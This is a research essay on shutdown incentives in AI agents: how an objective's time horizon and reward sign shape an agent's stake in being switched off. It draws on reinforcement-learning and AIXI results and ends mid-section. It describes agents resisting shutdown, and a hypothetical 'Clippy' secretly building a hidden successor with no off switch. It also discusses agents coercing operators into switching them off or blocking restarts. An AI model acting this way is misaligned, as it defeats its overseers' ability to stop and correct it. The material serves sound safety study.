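# Whether an AI agent's objective counts what happens after the agent is shut down

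## What an objective can say about the time after an agent stops

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, and the people running it will sometimes want to switch it off. The shutdown problem is the difficulty of building useful agents that let them do so. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind. He also drops the rule against causing shutdown, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

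Neither statement of the problem specifies what period the agent's objective covers. The objective may count only what happens while the agent is running, or it may count what happens for as long as the world exists. In the second case, events after shutdown still count, but the agent can no longer influence them. The period covered greatly affects what the agent loses by stopping and what it does just beforehand. Modellers often decide this without comment when they choose a notation.

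Here, an agent "cares" about something if that thing changes the score its objective assigns. This doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. Thornley similarly uses "know" and "want" as shorthand for saying that an agent acts as if it knows and wants things.

### Rewards and utilities

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the world into the agent, which learns and decides, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the environment is in some state, meaning its condition at that moment, and the agent picks an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and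 actions (Sutton and Barto also include the rewards). Here a trajectory continues after shutdown, when the environment keeps changing state but the agent takes no further actions.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards from now on. If the interaction might continue for ever, a plain sum can be infinite, so Sutton and Barto usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

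G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 39% of the same reward at the next step, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. With γ at 0, the agent considers only its next reward, and Sutton and Barto call it "myopic". Discounting reduces an event's weight according to how far in the future it is, whether or not the agent is still running then, so discounting alone doesn't determine whether anything after shutdown counts.

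Many tasks break into episodes, bounded stretches of interaction such as one play of a game, after which everything resets. Sutton and Barto represent the end of an episode as entry into a terminal state, which the agent never leaves and which gives zero reward from then on. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) has a matching result for the death of an idealised agent called AIXI.

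Sutton and Barto describe reward as a signal that passes from the environment to the agent. They treat it as coming from the environment even when the circuit that computes it is inside the robot's own body, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. In one of their examples, a robot receives +1 for each empty soda can it collects. If somebody switches the robot off and cans keep reaching the bin by other means, there is no further reward because no agent is running to receive it.

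A utility function assigns a number to each way the world could be, and the agent acts to make high-scoring worlds more likely. The post *Utility versus Reward function* distinguishes this from a reward, which is a function of the actions and observations so far and is something the agent receives. The agent never receives utility, and a world with no agent in it still has one. An objective written as a utility over worlds is therefore more likely to count what happens after the agent stops than one written as a reward signal, which tends to end with the agent.

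This is only a tendency, though. *Utility versus Reward function* proves that if an agent knows it will take only a fixed number of actions, rewards and utilities are interchangeable, meaning that for any objective of one kind there is one of the other kind that leads to the same choices. We can convert rewards to a utility by scoring each world by the total reward along the history it contains. To convert a utility to rewards, we can fix a reference policy (a rule for choosing actions) and reward the agent at each step for the change in expected utility, calculated as if it would follow that policy from then on.

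In the proof, expected utility after the last action no longer depends on any policy, because the agent will never act again, but it still depends on how the world is likely to go. A designer who wanted a reward-maximising agent to care about what happens after it stops could therefore give it a final reward that includes the expected value of everything that comes later. The proof shows that this is mathematically possible, though I suspect few designers would think to do it.

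The equivalence weakens when the agent might act forever. Every bounded, discounted reward function still has a matching utility function, but for some utility functions this method can't recover a matching reward function. In the post's counterexample, the agent has two actions and earns utility only if it always chooses the first. If the reference policy is to always choose the second, expected utility is zero at every point, so the derived reward is too. A reward-maximiser then has no reason to prefer always choosing the first. All of these results assume that the agent calculates its probabilities perfectly.

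Some designs fall between the two. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes agents that use reward as evidence about a true utility function over states, as a chess program might infer from its rewards which positions count as wins. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designer specifies the utility function, and the agent matches that specification to parts of its learned model of the environment. This kind of utility function is defined over the modelled world rather than a signal, so it could in principle cover times when the agent is no longer there to observe anything.

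### What counts as stopping

Shutdown here means the point after which the agent takes no further actions, which is stricter than ordinary usage. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot "must shut down" when its battery runs flat, but this is only a pause, because somebody rescues it, it receives a reward of −3, and it goes back to work. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares such a pause to a coma, since the agent can notice the gap afterwards and reason about it. An agent can't do this after permanent termination, and the paper adds that an agent whose formalism assumes an endless interaction can't learn about death from past suspensions, however many it has been through.

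*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes terminal states as those in which, from the agent's own perspective, its capacity to act, recover or influence future outcomes falls to zero. This is right about new influence, but the agent's earlier actions can still have effects. For example, a program it wrote may still be running, or a letter it sent may still be in the post. Whether those effects matter to the agent while it can still produce them depends on its objective.

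### Three objectives and two questions

Let w(t) be the score of the world at step t, and let T be the last step at which the agent acts. A while-running objective adds up the scores until the agent stops:

w(1) + w(2) + … + w(T)

A whole-history objective keeps adding, whether or not the agent is running:

w(1) + w(2) + w(3) + … , for as long as the world lasts

(If the world lasts for ever, this sum needs discounting or something like it to stay finite. A whole-history objective also needn't be a sum at all. It could be any ranking of complete trajectories.) A deadline objective stops at a step D that the designer fixes in advance:

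w(1) + w(2) + … + w(D)

The agent can often change T, by resisting shutdown or by seeking it, but it can't change D. Under a while-running objective, changing T changes the number of terms in the sum. A longer run is therefore worth more if every term is positive and less if every term is negative. For example, the maze robot in Sutton and Barto receives −1 for each step before it escapes, so it does best by escaping as early as it can.

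Whether an agent cares what the world is like after its shutdown is a separate question from whether it cares if or when shutdown happens.

Thornley's notation helps separate the question of whether an agent's objective counts what happens after shutdown from the question of whether it counts when shutdown happens. He writes a trajectory as a list of numbers, one for how far the agent achieves its goals at each step, and puts the word "shutdown" at the step where someone presses the button. An agent that discovers six facts, then two more, and then stops gets ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩. To justify using these lists, Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent between any two trajectories with the same numbers and the same shutdown step. So if two histories match until the button is pressed, the agent ranks them equally however much they differ afterwards, unless the earlier numbers already reflect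 the aftermath. On the natural reading, then, the objective does not count the aftermath. The question about timing remains open, because the notation doesn't determine how the agent ranks ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ against a longer list.

Thornley's first theorem concerns that comparison. Under six background conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the outcome in which somebody presses it will try to cause the pressing. Both results hold even if the agent doesn't care what happens after it is shut down.

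Thornley also quotes Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which conflates the two questions. A dead agent can't fetch coffee, but someone else might. If someone else does, an agent whose objective is that the coffee arrives loses much less by being shut down than one whose objective counts only the coffee that arrives during its own lifetime.

### Ten days of widgets

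Suppose an agent makes widgets in a world that lasts ten days. It spends day 1 building a machine and produces nothing. From day 2 onwards, the agent makes one widget a day by hand and the machine makes two. By default, the machine stops when the agent stops. But if the agent knows that a given day is its last, it can service the machine that day instead of making a widget by hand, and the machine will then run unattended through day 10. The score w(t) is the number of widgets made on day t, with no discounting.

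If the agent runs for all ten days, there are nine productive days at three widgets each, which makes 27. The while-running and whole-history objectives agree on this figure, because there is no time after shutdown for them to disagree about. (A deadline of day 10 gives the same figures as the whole-history objective throughout, since this world has no day 11.)

Now suppose the operators will switch the agent off at the end of day 4, and the agent knows this and can't change it.

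| Objective | Runs all ten days | Stops after day 4, no servicing | Stops after day 4, services the machine | Loss from shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While-running | 27 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| Whole-history | 27 | 9 | 20 | 7 |

Under the while-running objective, days 2 to 4 bring in nine widgets. Servicing the machine would reduce that by one and add nothing that counts, so the agent leaves the machine alone and finishes with a score of 9. Shutdown lowers its score by 18, three widgets for each of the six days it misses.

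Under the whole-history objective, servicing lowers the total at the end of day 4 to 8, but the machine then makes two widgets a day for six days, so the final total is 20, compared with 9 without servicing. The agent therefore services the machine. Shutdown reduces the final total by 7, because the agent loses the six widgets it would have made by hand on days 5 to 10 and the one it gave up on day 4.

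So the agent with no interest in the aftermath has far more at stake in staying on, because its objective gives no value to anything that happens after shutdown. It would give up anything short of 18 widgets to avoid the shutdown, while the whole-history agent would stop at 7. This is easy to get backwards, because an objective that ends with the agent sounds more modest than one that covers the whole future.

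The two agents would also be hard to tell apart by watching them work, because they behave identically throughout an uninterrupted ten-day run. They behave differently only when they know a shutdown is coming.

The whole-history agent's loss depends on what happens after it is shut down, and the figure of 7 comes from one particular set-up. If the machine can't be left running, the agent finishes on 9 and loses 18, the same as the while-running agent. If a human takes over on day 5, minding the machine and making a widget a day by hand, production continues at three a day and the total is 27. The agent then loses nothing by being shut down, even though its objective counts the aftermath. The loss can also exceed 18. If the owners plan to scrap the machine and every finished widget on day 5, and each scrapped widget counts as minus one, the whole-history total is zero and the loss is 27. The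 while-running agent loses 18 in all of these variations, because none of them changes anything it counts.

An agent that cares what happens after it is shut down can prepare harmlessly, by servicing a machine, but it can also prepare in dangerous ways. A comment under Thornley's post *The shutdown problem: incomplete preferences as a solution* imagines Clippy, an agent that wants paperclips over the long run and operates under a constraint meant to stop it from resisting shutdown. The commenter worries that Clippy might secretly build a successor that has no shutdown button and pursues paperclips by any means. Clippy would have a reason to hide the successor, since humans could fight it more easily if they knew about it. Under a rule that covered only its own button, Clippy would still care what happens after shutdown, and it could let itself be shut down while the successor kept pursuing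 paperclips.

A large loss from shutdown also doesn't show that an agent will resist. Thorstad makes this point against the familiar argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. He replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that survival can serve one of them without serving the whole set. Whether it serves the whole set depends on what the goals are and how much each one weighs. If the while-running widget-maker has a second goal, worth 20 widgets to it, of complying when someone asks it to stop, then complying after day 4 scores 29 and carrying on to day 10 scores 27. It therefore stops, even though stopping loses it 18 widgets.

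## Zero reward after the end: reinforcement learning's terminal state and AIXI's death

The while-running widget-maker gets nothing for days 5 to 10 because its sum has no terms for those days. People who build reinforcement learning systems usually inherit an objective like this from a convention for representing the end of an episode, and rarely choose it on purpose.

### A state that pays nothing

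Sutton and Barto use the zero-reward terminal state in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* so that one formula for the return can cover both episodes and tasks with no last step, such as controlling an industrial process.

In their example, an agent receives rewards of +1, +1, +1 and then zeros forever. The total is 3 whether we add up the first three rewards or all of them, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it is 2.71 either way. Formally, the trajectory continues after the end, but it only repeats a single state, which carries no information about what is happening in the world.

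All endings lead to the same terminal state, so a robot gets zero reward from then on whether it left the office tidy or on fire. If a designer wants the objective to count how an episode ends, the agent has to receive the reward for that by the last step. Sutton and Barto, for example, give different rewards for winning and losing a game.

The agent still uses the zero as a number when it compares its options, although the zero looks like a way of leaving the aftermath out. Sutton and Barto define the value of a state as the expected return from that state onwards, and they point out that the terminal state's value is always zero. Agents choose by comparing values, so an agent that can either stop or move to a state worth 5 will keep going, and if the other state is worth −5 it will stop. The convention makes stopping worth exactly as much as carrying on and earning nothing.

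Setting reward to zero after the end of an episode does no harm in a board game, since nothing happens on the board after checkmate and the program starts another game. But when the end of the episode represents switching off a machine in a world that carries on, zero reward implies that the world after shutdown is worth the same whatever happens in it.

An agent can keep receiving reward in a state it can't leave, so the designer has to decide what happens to reward after the end. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh distinguish an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave, from a terminating state, which ends the episode. If reward depends only on which square of a grid the agent enters, and the goal square is absorbing, the agent re-enters the goal at every step and receives the goal reward each time. According to the notes, the designer can instead reward only arrivals from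 neighbouring squares, or add an abstract state after the goal that exists only to represent that the episode is over.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A pair of exercises in Sutton and Barto brings out what the zero does. In the first, the task never ends, and the student has to show that adding a constant c to every reward leaves the agent's preferences alone. Each state's value rises by

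c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

If c is 1 and γ is 0.9, the value of every state rises by 10. This leaves the differences between states' values unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter.

The second exercise covers episodic tasks, such as running a maze, where the same does not hold. If n steps remain before the end, the shift adds c for each step, or cn in total without discounting, and nothing afterwards. An agent that can influence n therefore has a new reason to make it larger or smaller. The maze robot that gets −1 per step does best by leaving quickly. If we add 2 to every step's reward, it gets +1 per step and does best by never leaving.

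The shift changes the robot's behaviour because it applies to every reward except the zeros after the end. If it applied to those too, every return would rise by the same c / (1 − γ) and the robot would still hurry out. The sign of an agent's rewards matters because it shows whether running earns more or less than having stopped, which earns zero.

In another exercise, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that gets a reward of +1 for escaping a maze and zero at all other times, with no discounting. They ask why it is no better at escaping after much training. The return is 1 whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand. Each step before the escape is worth zero, as is each step after it, so the robot has no reason to hurry.

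Designers can also choose whether an event counts as an end. Sutton and Barto use the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where somebody sets the pole upright again after each fall. Suppose the pole falls every ten steps, each fall gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. For the same behavior of the cart and pole, the return is −0.39 if the first fall ends the episode, and about −0.59 if the task continues and later falls count as well.

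### Time-outs

Training episodes often end for reasons unrelated to the task. An experimenter stops the run after a fixed number of steps and resets it so that the agent meets a wider range of situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues asked in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) whether a learning algorithm should treat such a time-out as a true end. The standard test environments at the time treated it as one by default.

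The answer affects one term in a formula. Many algorithms keep an estimate v of how much each state is worth. When the agent moves from one state to the next and receives reward r, the algorithm nudges its estimate for the old state towards a target, which is normally r + γv(next state). Researchers call this bootstrapping, because one estimate leans on another. At a true end there is no next state to estimate, so the target is just r. At a time-out the programmer has to pick:

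- treat it as an end, with target r
- treat it as an interruption, with target r + γv(next state)

If the task is limited in time, the first target is correct. Pardo and colleagues add that the agent then needs to know how much time is left. Otherwise, two moments that look the same to it can have very different expected future rewards, and its estimate will average the two.

The paper's smallest example has two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap the agent can't leave, and it gives a reward of −1 at every step. If the episode lasts ten steps and the objective counts nothing afterward, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the tenth. The agent then collects its reward and leaves the world in the trap without receiving any penalty. If the objective kept counting rewards after the tenth step, jumping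 would be a mistake for any discount factor above 0.5.

The same thing happened in a less artificial setting, Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues ran episodes of 300 steps and gave the learner the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. In another of their tasks, an agent stuck behind a queue of cars could wait, with a 50% chance of advancing one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of advancing and a 10% chance of crashing. It learned to take more or less risk depending on the time left and the distance to the exit.

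When the limit is there only to make training convenient, the second target is correct, because the first leaves out rewards the agent would have gone on to earn. Pardo and colleagues compared the options in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and another worth 20 in a different corner. Each move reduced the reward by 1, and episodes lasted three steps.

- The standard agent, which treated the time-out as an end but didn't know how much time remained, always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time.
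- The agent that knew the remaining time went for the nearer goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The agent that treated the time-out as an interruption learned to go for the most rewarding goal.

Treating time-outs as interruptions let the Hopper robot keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours, after training in episodes of only 200 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures). The paper also includes a task in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another without end. A learner that treated time-outs as interruptions trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target at most. In tests of 1,000 steps, it reached far more targets than a standard learner did.

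In the second target, v(next state) estimates what the agent would earn if it kept acting from there. Neither target counts how the world fares without the agent, so the objective is while-running with either one. The targets differ in whether this particular stop is treated as the end of the run.

The label could still matter a great deal for shutdown. Suppose operators sometimes switch a robot off during training. If the software records this as a true end, the robot's value estimates for the states leading up to the shutdown leave out the rewards it missed. When those rewards are positive, the robot learns to avoid those states. If the software records a time-out instead, the estimates include the missed rewards as though nobody had intervened, and this pressure to avoid the operators disappears.

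The usual software now reflects the main point of these experiments. In 2022 the maintainers of Gym, the library that Pardo and colleagues used, replaced its single "done" signal with separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals. Its successor, Gymnasium, also keeps the two apart, but a training algorithm still has to use the distinction.

### Imitators that learned to survive, or to quit

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that the unexamined assumption of zero reward after the end also distorts adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a program learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a hand-written reward. A second program, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the pair resembles the expert's work. The learner gets more reward when D is higher. Since the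 discriminator is supposed to supply the whole reward, one would expect the expert's behaviour to determine everything the learner does.

A common choice of reward was −log(1 − D), which is never negative. When the reward after the end is zero, this gives the learner a bonus for every step it survives, regardless of what the expert did. Another choice was log(D), which is never positive, so it penalizes every step and the learner can avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

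Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much of the learner's success came from the bonus alone. They fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5 for every state and action, so the learner received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, where falling over ends the episode, it still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning, a standard method that copies the expert's recorded actions. Because the reward was zero after a fall, the learner learned to stay upright without any demonstrations, and staying upright is most of what a beginner at hopping needs to learn.

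When the expert's aim is to finish quickly, the bonus works against the learner. Kostrikov and colleagues give a toy case with a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. A learner could instead go from start to middle, back to the start, to the middle again and only then to the goal. Their discriminator gives about 0.3 for the move from start to middle, 0.477 for the move from middle to goal, and close to nothing for the backward move, which the expert never makes. With γ at 0.99, the returns are:

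expert's route: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

route with a loop: 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The loop scores higher because it collects the reward for the first move twice before the zeros begin. The expert's route would score higher only if the first move earned less than about 2% of the last move's reward.

They also tested the positive reward on a simulated robot arm, which had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. The learner completely failed to reproduce what these people did.

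A third method, called AIRL, uses log(D) − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. Early in training, though, most of the rewards are negative because the discriminator easily tells a clumsy learner from an expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners commonly ended their episodes early to escape the penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert.

They added the state after the end to both the expert's recordings and the learner's, and let the discriminator give it a reward like any other state instead of assuming the reward was zero. If the expert finishes early and the learner takes longer, the discriminator learns to treat the finished state as expert-like, so the learner gains reward by finishing. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from the human demonstrations.

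The learned reward corrects the agent's incentives about when the episode ends, but gives it no incentive to affect what happens afterward. Kostrikov and colleagues represent the state after the end by setting one indicator to 1 and every other feature to zero, which removes the positions of the blocks, the arm and everything else. The discriminator can therefore learn that experts prefer to finish the episode, but not that they prefer to leave the blocks in a neat row.

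### Death as missing probability

In all of these systems, a person or a software library had to set the reward after the end to zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, concerns an agent whose reward after death is zero even though nobody specified it.

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It adjusts the weights as percepts come in and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run it, but people use it to prove things about very capable agents in general.

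Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that predicts the next percept, and some programs stop producing output. No general procedure can filter these out, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. A hypothesis may therefore give probability 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to another, and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities that may sum to less than 1 a semimeasure.

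Martin, Everitt and Hutter propose that the missing 0.2 is the probability that the agent dies at that step. AIXI chooses each action from a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again. This fits the meaning of shutdown used here, though the history stops at that point instead of continuing.

Their Theorem 5 links this to the terminal state. Any environment with missing probability has a twin in which a special death percept takes up exactly that probability, gives zero reward, and, once it occurs, repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because value is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and the death percept adds zero to that sum. For example, if one percept has probability 0.5 and reward 1, and another has probability 0.3 and reward 0, the expected reward at the next step is 0.5. The twin adds 0.2 × 0, so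 the total is still 0.5. The same holds at every later step.

An agent of this kind therefore acts as if its reward after death were zero, though its design never specifies that value. It can also plan around death without an explicit concept of it. A designer would find nothing about shutdown in the agent's specification and might wrongly conclude that the agent is neutral about it.

The effect of death's implicit zero reward depends on the other rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter first consider an agent that already knows the true environment, so it has nothing to learn. Suppose that one available action leads to certain death. If all rewards are zero or above and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids the fatal action (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it takes the fatal action or another equally fatal one (Theorem 8). The proofs compare the value of death, which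 is zero, with the value of the other actions. Theorem 8 needs rewards strictly below zero because survival would tie with death if the agent could survive and earn exactly zero forever.

A range of rewards from 0 to 1 therefore makes death the worst thing that can happen to the agent, and a range from −1 to 0 makes it the best. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first range into the second, yet it would not change any choice made by an agent whose probabilities always sum to 1. The two theorems cover only death that is certain and immediate, and rewards that all share a sign. If rewards can be either positive or negative, or if death is only a risk, the agent's choice depends on the particular rewards and probabilities.

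### The shift in the widget example

Much of this depends on the period the objective covers, as the earlier widget-maker example shows. Suppose the factory now subtracts 4 from the score for each day the objective counts.

Under the while-running objective, the agent scores 27 − 40 = −13 over the full ten days and 9 − 16 = −7 if the operators switch it off after day 4. The agent that would have given up nearly 18 widgets to stay on now scores 6 higher when it stops, because each of the six days it misses would have added 3 for widgets and subtracted a charge of 4.

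Under the whole-history objective, the charge applies to all ten days whether or not the agent is running. The full run again scores 27 − 40 = −13. If the agent services the machine and is shut down after day 4, the score is 20 − 40 = −20, so shutdown still lowers the score by 7.

| Daily charge | Loss from shutdown, while-running | Loss from shutdown, whole-history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 7 |
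| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | −6 | 7 |

At a charge of exactly 3, the while-running agent is indifferent to whether the operators switch it off after day 4 or let it run to day 10. That indifference would vanish if the machine sped up or the factory changed its prices. Whatever the charge, the agent still has no reason to service the machine before it stops.

The whole-history agent is unaffected by the shift only because its world lasts ten days whatever it does. If it could end the world sooner, a daily penalty would give it a reason to do so, which would be considerably worse than a reason to switch itself off.

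### What survivors learn

Like real agents, AIXI doesn't start out knowing its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter show that this estimate is biased in one direction.

In an environment with a 10% chance of death at each step, the probabilities of all the percepts the agent could receive next add up to 90%. AIXI also considers a safe twin of this environment, where the agent never dies and the same probabilities are scaled up to total 100%. Each time the agent survives a step, the true environment had assigned the percept it receives 0.9 times the probability that the twin had. After 20 steps, the odds on the true environment relative to its twin have fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of their starting value. After 50 steps, they have fallen to about half a percent of it.

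Only the agent's death could be evidence of the risk, and the agent can't update on its own death. The odds it gives the true, risky environment over its safe twin therefore never rise, and they fall every time it survives a risk (Theorem 10). AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step also tends to zero, however dangerous the environment is (Theorem 11). The proof of Theorem 11 relies on AIXI's preference for short programs, but Theorem 10 also holds for agents that weight their hypotheses differently, as long as the safe twin is one of those hypotheses.

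AIXI stops expecting death only from dangers that it has faced and survived, so it doesn't conclude that it is immortal. Suppose that its only danger is a cliff, and that it never jumps. The environment where a jump is fatal and the one where it is safe then predict exactly the same percepts. AIXI's experience therefore favors neither, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

This suggests that an AIXI-like agent that has survived many shutdown attempts by luck will expect the next one to fail too. If its rewards are positive, it then sees less reason to guard against the operators. Systems that learn from many episodes, by contrast, get plenty of evidence about endings. A Hopper learner falls over thousands of times, and the training algorithm keeps running after each fall and adjusts the learner accordingly.

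### A tripwire made of negative rewards

Martin, Everitt and Hutter close with a tentative suggestion for AI safety. Existing proposals for tripwires, which shut a system down when it crosses some line, require somebody to specify the line, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way round it. Martin and his co-authors suggest giving the agent only negative rewards, so that it wants to end itself. It will then do so as soon as it is competent enough, instead of improving itself until it becomes a threat to people. Nobody has to specify or enforce a condition. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. They also warn that the agents people actually build may not behave like their idealised ones.

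The proposal removes the usual reason to resist shutdown. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent will manage to end itself at about the time it becomes dangerous. To do that, the agent only needs enough competence to reach whatever exit is available, which may be very little. The AIRL learners that Kostrikov and colleagues describe ended their episodes early, while they were still too unskilled to imitate anyone. An agent that quits this soon is safe but does no work. To get work out of it, the designers have to put the exit out of reach, and the agent then applies its growing abilities to defeating whatever keeps it running.

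If the agent can't easily bring about its own end, how it does so matters too. It counts nothing that happens afterward, so it has no reason to avoid methods that leave damage behind. It might frighten its operators into switching it off. It would also have a reason to make sure that nobody could restart it, which might endanger the people able to do so.

Theorem 10 adds a further difficulty for an agent that learns as AIXI does. If the agent survives five attempts at a method that should kill it half the time, its odds that the method is lethal, rather than safe but otherwise identical, fall by a factor of 32. It then has reason to abandon the shutdown method its designers provided and look for another.

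### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

The argument since Theorem 5 assumes that missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question that interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, although Hutter helped to propose it. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may just be a poor one. In their alternative interpretation, the missing 0.2 means the agent has no idea what comes next.

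An agent in this position has a set of candidate probability distributions, one for every way of spreading the missing 0.2 over the possible continuations. To choose between policies given this set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst. The agent calculates each policy's expected utility under every candidate distribution and picks the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest.

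The two readings give the same values if zero is the lowest possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward forever, as the death state does. The difference therefore doesn't appear when rewards are chosen between 0 and 1, as they usually are.

Wyeth and Hutter give a small environment in which the death and ignorance readings favor different policies. A safe action pays 1 each time. A risky action pays 2, but half the time the interaction breaks off before the reward arrives. They weight the first step by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. On the death reading, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that it gets the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step after a break, so the risky policy is worth 4/3. We can then subtract 3 from both rewards and recalculate the values.

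| Rewards (safe, risky) | Reading of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 | Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| −2, −1 | Death | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2, −1 | Ignorance, assuming the worst | −2 | −5/3 |

The shift reverses the agent's preference from safe to risky on the death reading. On the ignorance reading, the agent prefers the risky policy by 1/3 both before and after the shift. Generally, a constant shift doesn't change preferences on the ignorance reading, because the worst continuation moves by the same constant as everything else. The reversal between Theorems 7 and 8 therefore depends on the death reading and doesn't apply to intelligent agents in general.

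The tripwire would be lost too. An agent that assumes the worst after a break can never strictly prefer a certain break to another action, however negative its rewards are, because it treats the break as the lowest reward repeated forever. It is therefore cautious about endings whatever the reward range. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that such pessimism is justified, and they mention rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 as another possibility. They favor the Choquet integral partly because a computer can approximate its values from below, which isn't generally possible on the death reading when some rewards are negative.

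They also replace the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions. On the death reading, the designer can assign a utility to every infinite history and to every finite one, meaning any sequence of actions and percepts after which the agent might die. The utility must be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to it. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that earns 1 − 1/t for pressing a button at step t always does better by waiting one more step, so it never presses the button.

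When utilities are defined on finite histories, the designer has to say what each possible ending is worth, so stopping has no default value. The utility still depends only on what the agent did and perceived before it stopped. Events after shutdown can't affect it directly, but the designer can include an estimate of them. For the widget-maker, a plain sum of rewards gives 9 to a history that ends on day 4 without servicing and 8 to one that ends on day 4 with servicing. A designer who knows that the machine will keep running after the agent stops can assign 9 and 20 instead, and the agent will then service the machine before stopping.

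## Utility over the whole history of the world: shutdown as lost influence

To score the widget-maker's two endings at 9 and 20, a designer has to predict what the machine will do after the agent stops. An agent with a good model of its surroundings can make that prediction itself, and has a reason to if its objective is defined over the modelled world rather than the signals it receives.

### Scoring the model

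Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* describes an objective of this kind, though he was trying to solve a different problem. Suppose an agent has access to a "delusion box", which lets it set its own observations. An agent that values only what it receives will use the box to feed itself the best possible inputs. Hibbard's agent instead learns a model q of its environment. From its past actions and observations, h, it works out how probable each history z of the model's hidden states is. Its utility is the average over these:

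u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

In one of his examples, the agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches a variable in the environment. It can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it used the box, it would lose track of the variable and average 0.5, so it does not use it.

This agent values observing only as a means to an end. Hibbard notes that if the environment were deterministic and the agent had already learned it accurately, further observation would have no extra value. By the same reasoning, staying on is valuable to the agent only if it improves the world as measured by its objective.

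A model-based utility doesn't automatically cover the time after shutdown, though. Hibbard's agent adds up discounted utilities over its own future steps. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), evaluates utility at every step so that the agent's existence is a continuing process rather than a single episode, but this still assigns no utility to a world without the agent. For a whole-history objective, the designer has to extend the sum past shutdown by running the model forward with no actions from the agent and scoring the states it predicts.

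A utility function can count what happens after the agent is shut down only if the thing it scores can exist without the agent. If it scores whether the agent's action matches a variable, there is nothing to score after shutdown, because a stopped agent takes no action. Another of Hibbard's examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. That can still be scored after shutdown, since John Smith's health doesn't depend on whether the agent is running to monitor it.

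### A universe of regions

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its builders take special precautions. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) formalized the claim about resources mathematically.

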